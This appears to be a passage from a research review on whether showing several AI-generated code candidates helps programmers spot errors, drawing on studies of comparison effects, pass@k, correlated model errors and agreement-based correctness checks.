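People may also judge a suggestion more harshly when they can compare it with others. In *Getting the Right Design and the Design Right*, Tohidi, Buxton and colleagues (2006) tested this with three paper mock-ups of a touch-screen thermostat, which had the same functions but used dials, drop-down lists or sliders. Of 48 students and recent graduates, 36 tried a single design and 12 tried all three. They then rated the designs out of 10.

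| Design | Rating when seen alone | Rating when seen with the others | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dials | 9.08 | 8.13 | .004 |
| Drop-down lists | 8.83 | 8.39 | .064 |
| Sliders | 7.92 | 6.89 | .014 |

People who saw three designs also made fewer than half as many positive comments about each one. Negative comments increased significantly only for the sliders, the lowest-rated design. Three of the 12 people who saw all the designs rejected one outright, compared with none of the 36 who saw only one. A difference that large would be unlikely by chance (p = .013, Fisher's exact test), although people with three designs had three opportunities to reject one.

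This is the most direct evidence here that seeing alternatives makes people more critical, but it concerns opinions. Participants didn't have to decide whether to use a thermostat, and there was no right answer. Tohidi and colleagues describe the lower ratings as more accurate, but the experiment cannot establish that. Ratings fell for all three designs, which would also happen if comparison just made people harsher.

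The proposed explanation is also partly social. People testing a single design may praise it to avoid disappointing its makers, but when they see three, they can tell that nobody has settled on one yet. Programmers have less reason to be polite about a code model's suggestions. Comparison also did not make participants more inventive, since they offered no more substantial suggestions for improvement after seeing three designs than after seeing one.

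### Thinking of alternatives

Psychologists have long used alternatives to correct a different bias, in which people who explain how something might happen come to think it more likely. Asking them to explain the opposite outcome as well reduces this bias. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, tested whether the second outcome had to be the opposite of the first for this to work.

A second explanation might help for any of three reasons. People might average the two outcomes, become confused and choose the middle of the scale, or realise that the event is hard to predict and start to imagine further outcomes. Researchers can distinguish between these reasons by using events with more than two outcomes. For example, a pupil's work might improve, get worse or stay the same after a change of class. If people average, those who explain "improve" and "stay the same" should be more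 optimistic than those who explain "get worse" and "stay the same". If they imagine further outcomes, the two groups should make similar predictions.

Across three experiments, Hirt and Markman found that explaining a second outcome reduced the bias even when it was not the opposite of the first, as long as it seemed plausible. People also went on to consider outcomes nobody had mentioned. If the same process works with code, an alternative could help even when it is wrong. A programmer who sees two functions treat an empty list differently might also wonder about duplicate entries, which neither function handles.

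However, more alternatives are not necessarily better. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) studied hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as having been predictable. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and most also learned who had supposedly won. Some then listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won. In the second experiment, all 79 students estimated how likely the victory would have seemed beforehand.

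| | Estimated probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Did not know the outcome | 48% |
| Knew the outcome, listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew the outcome, asked for two alternatives | 54% |
| Knew the outcome, asked for ten alternatives | 68% |

Students who had to list ten alternatives thought the war's outcome was more inevitable than those who listed none. They managed nearly nine on average but found the task hard, and Sanna and colleagues argue that they took the difficulty as a sign that the war could have gone few other ways. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* reports two related experiments in which this effect disappeared when people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. Among the students, listing two alternatives did not significantly reduce the bias, so the study is better evidence that a long list does harm than that a short one helps.

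A coding assistant writes the alternatives, so the programmer does not experience this difficulty. The reversal is more relevant to tools that ask programmers to think of problems themselves. Someone who struggles to name ten ways a function could fail might conclude it is safe. A programmer might draw a similar conclusion when a model produces five nearly identical functions, but none of these experiments tested that.

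### From labels to programs

The film review and income prediction tasks had two possible answers, so a person who rejected the AI's answer had the other one ready. Programmers who reject the AI's code have no ready alternative, so they may accept it despite their doubts to save work. Disagreement may therefore reduce reliance less in programming than it did in these experiments.

The results on prediction sets depend most heavily on having labels to choose from. A model can assign a probability to each of 1,000 labels, but not to every program that would satisfy a request, and there is no guarantee that a handful of sampled functions will include a correct one. People can also read eight labels in seconds, whereas the IBM engineers found even five translations tiring. Prediction sets could work better for local choices, such as which of a few hash functions to use. Even then, the guarantee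 would only be as good as the examples used to set the cut-off. If those examples wrongly listed SHA-256 as the correct way to store a password, the set would reliably include it.

The effect of agreement is more likely to carry over to code, because it does not require a short list of answers. Participants in the Copilot and HiLDe studies treated repetition as a sign that code was right. The harm from general doubt should carry over too, since in any task it depends on how often the first suggestion is correct.

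Zhang and colleagues' finding about lists without the right answer may matter most for code. A participant shown ten wrong labels could still search for the right one, but had less reason to try than someone shown no list. A programmer shown five functions that all store passwords insecurely can also look up a better method, but may be just as unlikely to do so.

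## Why candidates from one model often share the same error

When the first suggestion is wrong, showing several candidates helps only if another candidate is right or the candidates disagree. The benefit therefore depends on how often candidates from the same model share an error.

### What pass@k measures

Benchmarks for code often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ candidates passes the tests for a task. To estimate it, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, generated $n$ candidates for each task, where $n$ is at least $k$, and counted the number $c$ that passed. For one task, the estimate is

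$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ candidates that contain only failures. If 2 of 10 candidates pass, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain only failures, so pass@5 is $1 - 56/252$, or about 78%. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

A high pass@k shows that a perfect chooser, who already knows which candidates pass, would do well, but not how well anyone else would do. One version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with a single candidate and 77.5% when Chen and colleagues generated 100 candidates and counted a problem as solved if any of them passed. When they instead picked the candidate with the highest average probability per token, the figure was 44.5%, a gain of about 7 of the 40 possible percentage points. People also fell far short of a perfect chooser in the TiCoder experiment.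 Every set of five suggestions contained a right one, so a perfect chooser would have scored 100%, but participants without tests decided correctly only 40% of the time.

### An illustration with five candidates

Imagine a model that is right 80% of the time and shows five candidates. If its errors are independent, each of the other four candidates is wrong with probability 0.2, whatever happened to the first. When the first is wrong, the probability that at least one of the others is right is

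$$1 - 0.2^4 = 99.8\%$$

Now suppose that the model always fails on 15% of tasks and is right 94.1% of the time on the rest. It is still right 80% of the time overall, because 0.85 × 0.941 = 0.80. But of the 20% of first candidates that are wrong, 15 percentage points come from tasks on which every candidate fails. Only the other 5 points come from ordinary tasks, where one of the four remaining candidates is almost certain to be right. The probability of finding a right one is therefore

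$$\frac{0.05}{0.20} \times \left(1 - 0.059^4\right) \approx 25\%$$

Whether the candidates disagree depends on whether the wrong ones match each other. If they all make the same mistake, a wrong first candidate meets disagreement only when one of the others is right, which is again 25% of the time. A right first candidate must belong to an ordinary task, and it meets disagreement when at least one of the other four is wrong:

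$$1 - \left(\frac{0.80}{0.85}\right)^4 = 21.5\%$$

Disagreement is then nearly as common when the first candidate is right as when it is wrong, so it is almost no help in judging whether that candidate is right. The last column of the table shows what changes if wrong candidates always differ from each other.

| | Independent errors, all alike | 15% of tasks always fail, errors alike | 15% of tasks always fail, errors all different |
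|---|---|---|---|
| First wrong: another is right | 99.8% | 25% | 25% |
| First wrong: candidates disagree | 99.8% | 25% | 100% |
| First right: candidates disagree | 59% | 21.5% | 21.5% |
| Chance the first is wrong if they disagree | 30% | 22% | 54% |
| Chance the first is wrong if they all agree | 0.1% | 19% | 0% |

In the middle column, a programmer who sees five matching candidates should lower her estimate of the chance of an error only from 20% to 19%. In the last column, agreement would prove the code correct and disagreement would be a strong sign of an error, although three times out of four the list would still contain no correct candidate to switch to.

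### How often errors coincide

For *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems, with five attempts for each combination of model, prompt and programming language. They discarded every program that failed any of three basic tests, as a programmer might after a quick trial, and recorded which of the other tests each remaining program failed.

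Two programs that each fail 5 of 20 tests would share 1.25 failures on average if their failures were independent. In the study, about 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than they would by chance. The figure rose to 72% on edge cases, such as the largest input that a problem allows.

The researchers then had groups of programs vote on each test. They compared the gain in fully correct results with the gain they would have seen if the programs had failed independently.

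| Share of the possible gain achieved | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 27% | 24% |
| From different models | 44% | 44% |
| All from one prompt | 41% | 42% |
| From different prompts | 44% | 44% |

Voting among programs from one model captured only about a quarter of the possible gain. A programmer can do better than a vote by acting on a single dissenting candidate, but only if there is one. The independence baseline treats all tests as equally hard, so some of the overlap in errors comes from hard tests that any author would fail, though the cause makes no difference to a programmer whose five candidates are all wrong.

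Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs and found both kinds of wrong answer from the illustration. On some problems, hundreds of programs failed in the same way, for example by running out of time on the same large inputs. On another problem, about arranging values on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, although most made the same mistake of relying on totals such as the grid's dimensions. A tool that compared their outputs would have shown disagreement even though most of them shared a mistake.

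The assumption that a model always fails on some tasks also resembles measured results. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) analyses a model of errors with the same form. Applied to the illustration, his formula gives a correlation of 0.71 between the errors of any two candidates. On questions outside programming, he measured a correlation of 0.80 between answers from one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. On 63 hard contest problems, 18 models all failed on the same five (8%, 95% confidence interval 3% to 18%).

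The request itself causes some shared errors. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote the same missile-defence program and often failed on the same inputs. This time, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex produced 48 versions that passed 200 screening tests. On a million random inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected by chance. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

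Voting still helped, since 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed. But the paper reports an average of 131 failures per group across all groups, so the remaining groups must have failed on about 416 of the 429 inputs on average. This would happen if roughly 18 of the 48 versions, written by supposedly different agents, shared one defect.

### Loss of variety after training

Post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, makes the model's answers more alike. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites earlier findings of this effect in summaries, reasoning and open-ended writing, and follows three versions of the open model Olmo 3 through their training stages. It attributes the loss of variety to the model's weights, not to writing out reasoning before an answer, so changing the answer format is unlikely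 to restore variety.

The evidence on code is similar, but there is less of it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) summarises research by Wu and colleagues, who found that a model's code varied less than the code it had learned from. Nogueira and colleagues compared C++ programs on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Pairs from the same model averaged 0.76, while pairs from different models averaged 0.55. Similar programs do not necessarily contain the same error, but they give a programmer fewer differences to notice.

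### Does agreement predict correct code?

*Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreement between programs predicts correctness. Five models from OpenAI and Google each wrote one program and ten further samples for each of 1,711 tasks. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged which programs would behave identically. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct program has a higher agreement score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

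| Tasks | AUROC of agreement, across models |
|---|---|
| Python contest problems | 0.83 to 0.87 |
| Basic Java problems | 0.62 to 0.70 |
| SQL database queries | 0.66 to 0.84 |

In the illustration, the share of other candidates that match the first would have an AUROC of about 0.54 if wrong candidates were all alike, and nearly 1 if they were all different. The Python results are closer to the second case, so wrong Python programs from one model seem to differ fairly often. The Java results are closer to the first. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that Java's rigid structure leaves less room for variety. Another possible reason is that the Java tests check things the problem descriptions leave out, so every sample contains the same wrong guess. That would fit with Gemini 2.5 Pro solving only 53% of the Java problems, which are meant to be basic, but 91% of the contest problems in Python.

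Five extra samples predicted correctness almost as well as ten, so a short list gives most of the information that a longer one would. But the researchers used a model to judge whether the programs behaved differently, while a programmer reading the list has to notice this themselves.

Running the programs gives a similar result. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, had 16 models write ten programs for each task in two collections of short Python problems. Differences between the programs' outputs on generated inputs revealed 69% of the tasks with errors in one collection and 66% in the other. Using fifty programs per task instead of ten raised detection by only 8 percentage points.

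Valentin and colleagues report no false positives, because two programs that give different outputs cannot both be right when only one output is correct. Disagreement between candidates therefore means that the model sometimes gets the task wrong, but the program on the programmer's screen may still be correct. In the middle column of the illustration, the first candidate is right in 78% of the cases where candidates disagree.

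Agreement between answers is much weaker evidence that they are correct when there are few ways to be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers to graduate-level science questions with four options each. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and that answer was wrong for 48% of those questions. Code allows many more kinds of mistake, so wrong programs should match by accident less often. But many small decisions in code, such as which hash function to use, are close to multiple choice, and the HiLDe baseline suggested the same insecure hash function every time.

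### Making the candidates differ

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to get more variety, but it makes each candidate worse. With an early Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for generating a single candidate and 0.8 for getting at least one correct candidate out of 100. In the illustration, extra randomness would cause more mistakes on ordinary tasks, and therefore more false alarms, without necessarily solving any of the tasks on which the model always fails. Wu and colleagues found that changing the temperature did not restore the missing variety in code. A tool could at least avoid making the first candidate worse by generating it at a low temperature and using a higher one only for the alternatives.

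In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, asking the model for unconventional solutions reduced the share of fully correct programs from 40.0% to 37.8%, and programs written under different prompts failed together almost as often as programs written under the same one. The request was for creativity in general. A prompt that named a particular algorithm or library for each candidate might work better, but someone would have to know which ones to name.

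Using different models reduces shared errors the most. All twelve models gained more from voting with other models than with further copies of themselves. The best pair achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five. However, mixing models means that some candidates come from weaker ones. The most reliable pair produced correct results 97% of the time, while GPT-OSS, the stronger of the two, reached 98% alone.

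Chen's results support the same conclusion. Combining three different models of similar accuracy beat combining three answers from the best one by 2.7 percentage points on average. But when he had every possible trio from 15 models vote on harder questions, regardless of the models' accuracy, the vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of legal questions, yet their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong about a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

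A lower correlation may also be worth less than it sounds. If two models accept false claims with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both accept the same false claim with probability

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term remains even when the correlation is zero. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used simple classifiers to read models' verdicts on factual and arithmetical claims from their internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptances fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a second model for its accuracy may therefore matter as much as choosing one from another company.

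Grouping candidates by behaviour does not change their quality, but it takes computing time and the code must be able to run. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* describes a system that does this and returns nothing when too few candidates agree. With 100 programs per task from two models, the system cut the error rate of the returned programs from about 65% to 2%. The few wrong programs it still returned came from misreading the request, the kind of error that candidates are most likely to share. A stricter threshold removed the errors completely, but the system then answered only 15.6% of the tasks.

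### What happens as models improve

Better models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be more uniform. If training removes random errors first, the remaining errors will come from tasks that the model misinterprets every time.

Good evidence for this comes from outside programming. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models of different sizes general-knowledge and science questions, and counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all repeated it. As models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, so they made up a larger share of all errors. Methods that detect errors by looking for disagreement did no better than guessing on many of the self-consistent ones.

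Nobody seems to have made an equivalent measurement for code, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In Bouchard and colleagues' SQL tasks, agreement was most informative for the least accurate model, GPT-4o mini, and least informative for Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the two most accurate. The Java results do not show this pattern. Nogueira and colleagues found that samples from the stronger models still tended to fail together, but did not report whether repeated errors made up a larger share of the total. Most of these models are also much less capable than today's best.

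Studies also disagree about whether mixing models will keep working as models improve. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, versus 33% by chance. This happened more often when the two models were more accurate. But in Nogueira and colleagues' programming tasks, the stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, apparently because the stronger models avoided simple mistakes that weaker ones shared. The question format may explain the difference, since strong models that miss a multiple-choice question have probably all chosen the most plausible wrong answer.

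Disagreement does not necessarily become a worse warning as the share of shared errors rises, because false alarms become rarer too. Suppose a better model makes the same error in every candidate on 4% of tasks and is right 99% of the time on the rest. When its first candidate is wrong, the five candidates disagree only 19% of the time, down from 25% in the earlier illustration. When the first is right, they disagree 4% of the time, down from 21.5%. A programmer who sees a disagreement should raise her estimate of an error from 5% to 20%, a much larger change than before. However, four out of five wrong suggestions will come with no disagreement.
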